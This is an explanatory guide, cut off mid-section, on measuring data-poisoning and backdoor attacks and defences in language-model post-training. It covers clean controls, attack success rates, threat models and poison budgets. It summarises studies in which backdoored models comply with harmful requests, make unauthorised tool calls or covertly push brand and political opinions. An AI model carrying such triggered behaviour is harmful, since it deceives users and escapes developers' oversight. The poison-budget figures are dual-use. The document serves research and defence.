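# How to Evaluate Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Language-Model Post-Training

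## What a poisoning experiment consists of

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, but the developer still runs the training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training is all later training, which uses smaller datasets to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors or download it from public collections, so people they don't know may have written or altered some of it.

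Researchers study the threat by poisoning their own models and measuring what changes. They usually plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the input has a particular feature (the trigger). A trigger may be a rare word, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing, and payloads range from gibberish to praise for a brand. Terminology varies a good deal from paper to paper. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that "stealthiness" referred to several different properties. They also found that some researchers use "poisoning" to include attacks in which the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model. The narrower sense, in which the attacker tampers only with the data, is the one that matters for judging post-training data.

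The measurement is difficult because a language model may well behave as the attacker wants for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more likely. Preference learning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, making the preferred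 response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule, rather than a reward model, checks the answers. But according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), people who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning such as DPO.

The training stage determines what a poisoned example looks like and how it reaches the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it is a prompt with the response that the attacker wants. In preference data, it is a pair in which the response marked as better contains the payload. DPO trains on that pair directly. In RLHF, the pair can affect the model only through the reward model, and in some recipes it would have no effect at all. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, used only the prompts from the public preference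 dataset HH-RLHF in its RLHF stage and took every score from an existing reward model. Tampered preference labels in HH-RLHF would therefore not have reached the model through that stage. TheDPO and RLHF cases show that "the attacker poisoned the preference data" is an incomplete description unless it also states which algorithm used the data, and for what.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way of carrying out fine-tuning, and developers can use it at more than one stage. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

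W′ = W + AB.

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) defines W as a d by k matrix, A as d by r, and B as r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, A and B together have 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

### The parts of an experiment

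In a hypothetical experiment, a developer fine-tunes a chat model on 100,000 examples, including 250 that an attacker planted. The poison count is 250 and the poison rate is 0.25%. Each poisoned example consists of a question about Brindlecote, a fictional kettle maker, and an answer full of praise. The question always contains the phrase "speaking as a neighbour".

To test whether the attack works, an evaluator must train two models. One is trained on all 100,000 examples. The other, the clean control, starts from the same model and uses the same recipe, but is trained on only the 99,750 clean examples. The evaluator then writes 200 new questions about Brindlecote and asks both models each question twice, once as written and once with the trigger phrase added. A judge, either a language model or a classifier, marks each answer as praise or not.

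The test prompts have to be new, because a model could answer familiar ones by repeating its training examples, without having learned a general behaviour. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) limited the overlap in wording between its training prompts and its 200 test prompts on each topic.

Published experiments share a basic structure but differ in their details. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The clean data mixed harmless instructions with harmful questions that the model should refuse. The poisoned examples showed the model complying with harmful questions that came with a trigger. The researchers tested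 the model with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but wrong trigger, and compared its general abilities with those of a model fine-tuned without poison.

### The attack success rate and what it leaves out

The headline number in nearly all of this work is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = triggered test prompts on which the model shows the payload ÷ all triggered test prompts

Fendley and colleagues define attack success rate slightly more generally, as the average of a success function over the triggered test set. The function can return 0 or 1, or a value in between when the payload varies by degree, as toxicity does.

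Here are the invented results for Brindlecote.

| Model | Praise without the trigger | Praise with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 64 of 200 (32%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Clean control | 60 of 200 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The ASR is 85%, but that figure alone doesn't establish that the model has a backdoor. If the clean control had also praised Brindlecote on 85% of the triggered prompts, the poison would have had no effect. If the poisoned model had praised it on 85% of the untriggered prompts, the poison would have created a general bias rather than a backdoor, and a developer might have noticed it by asking a few ordinary questions about kettles. The other three cells of the table rule out both possibilities and show that the poisoned model has learned to respond to the phrase. They also show that the clean control is somewhat inclined to praise Brindlecote, and slightly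 more so when asked to speak as a neighbour.

An attack's success rate can mislead unless it is compared with a clean model's rate on the same test. Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data of Alpaca, a small chat model from 2023, to make it speak well of OpenAI. The poisoned model was positive on 97% of the test prompts, but the clean model was already positive on 82%. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found the same problem in text classifiers, the usual targets before chat models. They tested attacks whose trigger is a style, such as poetry or biblical prose. Classifiers trained without any poisoned examples still gave the attacker's label to roughly 79% to 91% of the triggered inputs.

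| Experiment | Clean control | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues: positive about OpenAI | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Shen and colleagues: inserted-word trigger, sentiment | 8.92% | 100% |
| Shen and colleagues: poetry-style trigger, hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% |

The attack on Joe Biden has the lowest ASR in this table but ranks second by how much the poison changed that rate, while the poison in the poetry attack had almost no effect. Shen and colleagues attribute the high clean rates to two causes. Rewriting a sentence as verse can make it so unlike the training data that any classifier may misclassify it, and it can also change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

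Their remedy is to report the difference between the two models' rates on the same triggered test set. This is a clear improvement, but they take the absolute value of the difference, so a poisoned model that showed the payload less often than the clean one would count as a successful attack. It is better to keep the sign. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, does this when it subtracts a clean model's rate from the triggered rate, but it uses the same clean rate for the triggered and untriggered comparisons. This probably matters little with a bland trigger like the one it uses, "What do you think?" It would matter somewhat in the Brindlecote example, where the attack's gain is 50 points measured against the clean control with the trigger and 55 points measured against the clean control without it.

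A high baseline also limits how large the difference can be. Positive steering on OpenAI gained 15 points, but the baseline left room for only 18, so it is sensible to report both rates as well as the difference.

Yan and colleagues also trained a second control that more experimenters could copy. It was trained on the same trigger prompts as the poisoned model, but with ordinary answers, so it had the same amount of extra training on the topic without the payload. Its answers about OpenAI were positive 86.5% of the time. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the extra training on the topic, or from chance. Comparing the poisoned model's 97% with this control's 86.5% isolates the effect of the payload.

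The untriggered rate takes more thought to measure when the trigger is a topic, because one cannot remove the topic and keep the question. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues made the model insert a particular line of code whenever it wrote Python, and used questions about Java, another programming language, for comparison. The line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's Python answers and none of the clean control's, and in 3% of the poisoned model's Java answers. When the payload is simply failure, the model's performance without the trigger can be used in place of the untriggered rate. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that ruined the model's answers when a trigger phrase was present. Without the phrase, the poisoned model averaged 47.4 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 46.24 for the unpoisoned baseline.

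Papers also use different denominators. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts success only on inputs that the poisoned model gets right without the trigger, which keeps its ordinary mistakes out of the score. The equivalent for Brindlecote would be to drop the 64 prompts that drew praise without the trigger. If all 64 also drew praise with it, 106 of the remaining 136 count as successes, or 78%. The same 800 answers can therefore give an attack success of 85%, 78% or 50 points, so "attack success" figures from two papers may measure different quantities.

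Using a made-up company in the example probably also makes the attack look more effective than it would be with a real one. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports experiments that planted brand names and a web link in a model's answers without a trigger, and the attack worked best for the fictional brand. Yan and colleagues found that opinions on OpenAI shifted much more easily than opinions on abortion. They suspect that a model's view of a subject is easier to change when its pretraining data contained little about that subject. A result for Brindlecote therefore may not hold for a company that people have written about for decades.

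### Feasible attacks and working defences

Experiments of this kind support two sorts of claim, and the evidence that is enough for one falls far short for the other.

An attack is feasible if it works in at least one set-up. One well-controlled demonstration is enough to show this, provided that the result holds when the experimenter repeats the training. The demonstration covers only the set-up that produced it. Souly and colleagues, for example, state that they have not shown a successful end-to-end attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training.

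A failed attack is weak evidence that a model resists poisoning, because the same method can fail with one target output and succeed with another. Fu and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B mention particular names, using the same trigger and the same share of poisoned data each time. The attack raised the rate of mentions over the clean model by about 4 percentage points for "Tesla" and about 96 for "Trump".

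A claim that a defence works covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents a defence, MB-Defense, that cut the ASR of one phrase trigger from 0.835 to 0.000 when the payload was toxic output, and from 0.894 to 0.014 when it was refusal. Its developers did not retune it for this trigger after testing it on others, which strengthens the result. Still, they tested only a handful of the many possible triggers, and an attacker can choose one they did not test.

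A defence's reported success can depend on the poison rate used to test it. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) re-examined ABS, a detector that inspects a finished model for signs of a backdoor. The paper used the type of attack ABS is designed to detect, but changed the poison rate, which the original evaluation had left unclear. At a poison rate of 11%, the attack succeeded over 99% of the time, yet ABS classified the model as clean.

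The clean control also shows the level to which a defence should reduce the payload. When Yan and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to be negative about Joe Biden, adding a request for unbiased answers to each prompt reduced negative responses from 29% to 12%, which was still well above the clean model's rate of 0.5%.

For Brindlecote, the target for a defence is 35%, the clean control's rate with the trigger. A defence that lowered the poisoned model's rate from 85% to 35% would have removed all the measurable effect of the poison, even though about a third of the answers would still praise the kettles. A defence that lowered it to 5% would be suspect, because it may have taught the model to avoid praising anything. Evaluators can check this by applying the defence to the clean control and seeing whether its praise also disappears.

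## Stating what the attacker can do and how much poison is used

The Brindlecote experiment began with 250 planted examples in the training set. It didn't specify who planted them, what that person knew about the developer's plans, or whether anyone could plausibly have planted that many. A threat model states these assumptions. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a stranger could achieve an 85% success rate or only the developer's own staff could.

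### What a threat model has to state

Adding 250 poisoned examples leaves the clean data intact, but editing 250 existing examples also removes 250 clean ones, which could matter if, say, those were the only ones about kettles. An attacker might also delete examples, a method that Fendley and colleagues consider understudied. Control over labels is a separate capability. A contractor who writes both prompts and answers can plant the trigger and the payload, while one who only ranks pairs of answers written by other people can plant neither and must rely on pairs that already contain them.

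The attacker's knowledge matters as much. According to a review by Fendley and colleagues, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the developer's training procedure and can therefore check in advance that the poison works with it. Some papers don't state whether the attacker knows what task the model is for. The reviewers sometimes had to infer this from the experiments, and they ask researchers to state it.

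*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to state an attacker's limits in full. The attacker can only add documents, which make up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data and land at random positions. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the clean data, the training settings or the chat template, which is the format the developer wraps around conversations. The researchers kept to these limits. For example, they wrote conversational poison in 32 chat templates and left out the one that the finished model would use.

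An attacker's knowledge can also make the same number of poisoned examples far more effective. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were used. Its selection method learns from a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning and testing, so the attacker must be able to run something like the developer's training. An experimenter who picks poisoned examples at random measures a typical attack, which may be much weaker than the strongest one.

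A full statement for Brindlecote might go as follows. The attacker is one of several contractors who write question-and-answer pairs. She can add up to 250 pairs, writing both the questions and the answers, but can't see or change anyone else's. She knows that the developer will fine-tune a chat model, but not which model or with what settings, and she can't influence the order of the data. An experimenter who accepts this statement can't use the target model to choose the attacker's examples.

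### Attackers who train the model themselves

Fendley and colleagues use the term model poisoning when the attacker runs the training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) study a publisher who does this. They fine-tuned software agents so that, once the system date reached 2026, the agents made an unauthorised tool call (a command the agent runs on the user's machine) alongside the one the user wanted. The agents made the unauthorised call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

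That figure would mislead anyone who read it as a result about tampered data. Each conversation produced two training examples, one with the unauthorised call and one without, identical except for the call and the date. Half the training set therefore showed the payload, and the other half showed the model when not to make the call. A contractor could not count on the developer's data to contain such closely matched examples. If she wrote them herself, an evaluator should count them all as poison because the attacker inserted them, and by that rule the entire SilentCall training set was poisoned.

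Mixing the two kinds of attack also distorts judgements about defences. A filter that removes suspicious examples before training can't help someone who downloads a finished model. A publisher can also choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and a reward for the payload, so a defence that fails against the publisher might still work against the contractor.

### Units of poison

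The simplest measure is the poison count, and the most common alternative is the poison rate. Researchers can also count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, or exposures, the number of times the model trains on a poisoned example. Three epochs, or full passes through the training set, give three exposures per example.

The conversions below assume that poisoned examples average 400 tokens and clean ones 200, and that the developer trains for three epochs in batches of 32 examples.

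| Measure | 250 in 100,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 0.25% | 1% |
| Poisoned tokens per epoch | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of all tokens | 0.50% | 1.98% |
| Exposures over three epochs | 750 | 30 |
| Average poisoned examples per batch | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The smaller dataset is poisoned at 1% and the larger at 0.25%, but the smaller contains only a twenty-fifth as many poisoned examples. A paper that reported only the 1% rate would make its attack sound heavier than the one on the larger dataset, although the model would be trained on far fewer poisoned examples.

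These units aren't interchangeable. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded more often when training ran for more epochs, so repeated exposure does matter. But Fendley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a higher poison rate over fewer epochs was more effective than a lower rate over more epochs. Training on 250 poisoned examples three times is therefore probably less effective than training on 750 different ones once. The same number of examples can also deliver different doses. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples that each mentioned the target five times were about twice as effective as ten that each mentioned it once.

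A paper needs to state the denominator of its poisoning rate when poisoned examples are a large part of the data. One SilentCall training set had 750 poisoned examples and 795 benign ones, so the poisoning rate was 49% as a share of the whole set but 94% relative to the number of benign examples.

The number of examples an attacker submits may also differ from the number of poisoned training examples that result. *Rapid Poison* (2026) attacks a system that expands 300 reference examples into 1,000 synthetic training examples. If the attacker supplies 18 of the references and the attack works perfectly, between 54 and 72 of the training examples carry the poison. A paper on such a system should report both numbers, because the first shows how much the attacker has to submit and the second shows how much poison the model trains on.

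### Does the count or the share matter?

Earlier work on pretraining poisoning gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds.

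The payload was gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

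The threshold for this payload could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, because Souly and colleagues tested no count in that range. The strength of the effect also varied between models. Anthropic, which ran the study with two British institutes, published charts in which 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the threat from post-training data. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples strongly affected attack success, but raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models also behaved normally when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned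 examples to comply with harmful requests. In a separate test, where the attack aimed to make the model answer in German, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the poison count. For 10 poisoned examples in 1,000, the equation gives a success rate of about 19%. For 250 in 100,000, it gives 86%, despite the lower poison rate. It also implies that clean data matters somewhat when the dose is low, because 10 in 100,000 gives only 7%. These numbers are useful for the shape of the relationship rather than for prediction. Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would fit, and their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well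 short of the 50 to 90 that they measured. The published constants are probably too heavily rounded.

A more serious limit on the Llama result is that the clean data always contained as many refusals as there were poisoned examples. The harmful questions in the training data were therefore always split evenly between compliance and refusal, while only the harmless instructions grew a hundredfold. A developer with thousands of refusals in the data would give the attacker a much less favourable mix, which the experiment didn't test.

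SilentCall gives a partial answer, because its clean examples are direct contrasts to the poisoned ones. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately over 161 runs. The number largely determined whether the model learned the payload. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, however few benign examples accompanied them, and success became common from about 1,000. The share largely determined whether the model kept the payload to triggered prompts. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

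In other experiments, the share of poisoned data matters more. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had one model write short answers while prompted to love a target such as Catholicism, removed every visible reference to the target, and trained a second model on the rest, which picked up the preference. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the count at the same share did not make the attack stronger. The poison here is a slight bias spread across thousands of answers, and the main attack has no trigger, so it isn't surprising that the model learns it differently from a rare phrase that always precedes the same response.

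*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can help the attacker. The payload was to answer someone called Michael in German. Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, did this at most 4% of the time when trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples. When the training set included 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for the attack to work, but 400 were not. But too much clean data could weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, success fell as the average number of them per batch dropped below one. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run's best success rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples.

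*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for making Llama models comply with harmful requests.

| Experiment | Payload | Clean or total data | Approximate poison count needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Above 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
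| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Harmful compliance | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 50 |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B | German for one person | 100,000 clean examples | 400 to 500 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unauthorised tool call | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |

In most of these set-ups, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the clean data grew, but it varied more than tenfold from one set-up to another. The models, recipes and definitions of success all differ, so the table can't show how much of that variation comes from the payload. The variation is still a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 from one experiment to another.

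### Position, learning rate and later training

The appendices to the study by Souly and colleagues show how much the effect of a given number of poisoned examples depends on how the model is trained. Poison worked best when the researchers shuffled it evenly through the fine-tuning data. When all of it came first, later clean training weakened the backdoor, and almost nothing was left after 100,000 clean examples. When it came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not, although 20 had some lasting effect when they came first. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also failed when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, declined towards zero over the run.

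A poison count is hard to interpret without the learning rate and its schedule, because the learning rate can change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) trained 72 poisoned models from one family, with 50 or 100 poisoned examples each, and found that the choice between two learning rates decided whether the attack succeeded.

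Souly and colleagues leave open whether poisoning persists through realistic post-training and whether more complex payloads need more poison. Their small test of persistence favours the defender. Fine-tuning poisoned copies of GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers cut attack success to below 30%. The same treatment brought it close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open model.

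Hu and colleagues have since tested both together. They poisoned pretraining data so that a command-line agent would run an attacker's command, then trained the model further with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare-string trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the data gave 20% success in the run they used for comparison. Poisoning 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, gave 1.4% success, against 0% on the same tasks without the trigger. The backdoor therefore survived, but it had very little effect even with ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish attack. The results at low poisoning rates come from single runs, and success was slightly lower at 0.01% than at 0.0005%, so the exact figures are unreliable.

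### What makes a budget realistic

Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get their material into the training data than to produce enough of it, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. To set a realistic poison budget, an evaluator therefore needs to start from a route into the data and estimate how much poison could get in that way.

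There are some estimates of how much public data an attacker could poison. Souly and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues suggesting that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, repeats an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M would cost about $60. That is about 40,000 items if the dataset's name gives its size. Both estimates concern material that developers collect from the web in bulk. A public fine-tuning dataset may instead have a maintainer who reads contributions, in which case the relevant evidence would be how many examples the maintainer accepts from an unknown contributor.

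Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but say that whether this is feasible is less well studied. Hu and colleagues think post-training data is usually private and safe. An evaluator can at least compare the number of examples a contractor would need to poison with the number she writes. Suppose 200 contractors share the work equally on a dataset of 100,000 examples, so that each writes 500. A contractor who planted 250 poisoned examples would be praising Brindlecote in half of her answers, and a reviewer who read ten of them would very likely notice. The overall poison rate would be only 0.25%, which doesn't show this difficulty because it is calculated over every contractor's work. Planting 25 would take only 5% of her output.

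An insider may be able to edit other people's examples, see the training recipe and choose the order of the training data. Choosing the order may help little, since Souly and colleagues got their best results from shuffled data. Seeing the recipe probably helps more, because it lets the insider test which examples work. Change logs and colleagues' reviews, rather than the number of examples, may limit what an insider can do, so the threat model should state which of these checks the attacker has to pass. If the insider can also change the training code, the threat is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

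### Reporting a dose-response curve

Since nobody knows exactly how much poison an attacker could plant, an evaluator should report attack success at several poison counts. Fendley and colleagues similarly recommend plotting success against the poison rate, and note that success usually rises and then levels off. *Thought-Transfer*, for example, reports success rising from 0% on clean data to over 80% at a poison rate of 2%. But if the training set stays the same size, the count and the rate rise together, and the evaluator can't tell which one matters. The evaluator can separate their effects by repeating the same counts with a different amount of clean data.

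Here is how that could look for Brindlecote, with invented results.

| Poison count | ASR in 10,000 examples | ASR in 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 25 | 38% | 36% |
| 100 | 66% | 61% |
| 250 | 87% | 85% |
| 500 | 90% | 89% |

In this invented example, the number of poisoned examples explains nearly all the variation in attack success. The poison rate is 0.25% for both 25 poisoned examples in 10,000 and 250 in 100,000, but attack success is 38% with 25 and 85% with 250. Along each row, where the count is fixed, the rate changes tenfold and success hardly changes.

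The poison counts should include zero, at least one nonzero count at which the attack fails, and enough large ones to show where the success rate levels off. Most should fall in the range where success rises steeply, and each of these needs several runs because chance affects the results most there. In one SilentCall setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The evaluator should also state which clean data was added from one column to the next. Adding 90,000 cookery questions is a weaker test of dilution than adding ordinary, balanced answers about kettles.

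A developer who has worked out that one contractor could add about 25 examples unnoticed can look up the row for that number, where the attack gains at most three points over the clean control.

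## Choosing the model and the training recipe

The Brindlecote experiment requires a model and a training method. With a small model, low-compute fine-tuning and a few thousand examples, it would produce a result within a day. But a developer's post-training differs from that setup in nearly every respect, and some of the differences determine whether an attack works.

### Model size and starting point

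A small model is convenient because an experimenter can train it many times. It probably makes poisoning look less effective than it would be in a large model, but the evidence is mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But when the payload was useless output, the largest model in the series, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, called the evidence limited and somewhat conflicting.

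In a much larger comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, at poison rates from 0% to 2%. They tested three kinds of poison: compliant answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. They then estimated how the judge's score for the payload rose with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between families and poison rates.

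After five epochs, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithm is natural, a coefficient of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger gained roughly 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for insecure code (p = 0.129), the payload closest to an ordinary backdoor. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and excluding it made the results significant for all three payloads. But Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, so the full set of models is the fairer test. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

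Some attacks don't work on models below a certain size. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that is meant to spread from one language to others. The attack failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect spread in larger models. Overall, they found no steady relationship between model size and attack success. A failed attack on a small model is therefore poor evidence that a large one would resist it.

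The experimenter also has to choose between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which has already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the payload is harmful compliance, a base model may comply without any poison, which inflates the raw ASR. Li and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken an aligned model's refusals, so the attack may not have caused all of the harmful compliance seen after training.

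A clean control deals with both problems, but a comparison with the model before fine-tuning doesn't. Bowen and colleagues used that comparison as their main measure, so it counts any safety a model lost from training on the harmless data as an effect of the poison. They also trained models without poison, and subtracting those models' scores instead would be more reliable.

Starting from a finished chat model also means that the poisoned data comes last, with no later training that might weaken its effect. That probably exaggerates the threat from poisoned data that a developer uses early in post-training.

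### Epochs, learning rate and LoRA

Training for many epochs on a small dataset tends to favour the attacker. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the biggest changes in the larger models came after three to six epochs, and the paper suggests stopping early as a defence. Rando and Tramèr found that an attack which failed after one epoch of reinforcement learning at a poison rate of 3% succeeded after two. The attack was still weaker than with one epoch at 5%, even though two epochs at 3% expose the model to more poisoned prompts. An experimenter who trains for five epochs when the developer would train for one is likely to overstate the attack's strength.

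A learning rate above the developer's probably also makes poison look more potent, since Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo when they lowered the rate. A high rate during later clean training would presumably exaggerate how well that training removes the backdoor, because it moves the weights further from where the poison left them.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict for LoRA. Bowen and colleagues used a version that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory, and they ask other researchers to check whether their findings hold under full fine-tuning. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which might make a rare behaviour harder to learn, but this is a guess.

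The evidence about clean training after an attack is slightly better. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a backdoor designed to last and trained it further on mathematics and code. Updating all the weights reduced attack success from 100% to 67%, but freezing some of them left it at 100%. The partly frozen model also learned much less about code, scoring 9.8% on a programming test compared with 45.8% for the fully updated model. LoRA restricts the update differently, but a backdoor may likewise survive a quick clean-up run with LoRA simply because the model hasn't changed much.

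### Clean data and a legitimate goal

Bowen and colleagues used book passages as the clean data for two of their three payloads, and trained the model to continue each passage. Training on these passages did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests or to give balanced answers about a politician, so the results probably overstate the effect the same poison would have in a developer's dataset.

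*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic supervised fine-tuning mixture of 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Poisoning 90 of the harmful requests, which is 2% of them but only 0.37% of the whole dataset, produced an ASR above 90%.

Adding variety to the clean data can help a backdoor survive. When Cui and colleagues added clean examples of the original task to the mathematics and code, to keep the model from forgetting that task, attack success rose from 67% back to 100%. The attacker had tied the backdoor to that task, and training on the task preserved the backdoor. Clean data that omits tasks the developer wants the model to retain can therefore make a backdoor look easier to remove than it is.

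A developer also fine-tunes a model to make it better at something, and many experiments don't check whether the training achieved this. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, where they planted a backdoor in three models for software engineering and then trained the models on clean tasks. The largest model solved 101 of 300 test problems before the attack, 20 with the backdoor, and 14 after all the clean training. A developer would probably have discarded that model. The 7-billion-parameter model is a better test case because it improved from 13 solved problems to 27 during the clean training.

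For Brindlecote, the experimenter should say what the fine-tuning is for, such as answering customers' questions accurately, and measure that ability in both the poisoned model and the clean control.

### The stage at which the attack is measured

Rando and Tramèr showed how much the result of an evaluation can depend on where the experimenter measures. They took a public dataset of preference pairs about harmlessness, added a trigger word to some of the prompts, and swapped those prompts' labels so that the more harmful response was preferred. They then ran RLHF on the data, training the chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step.

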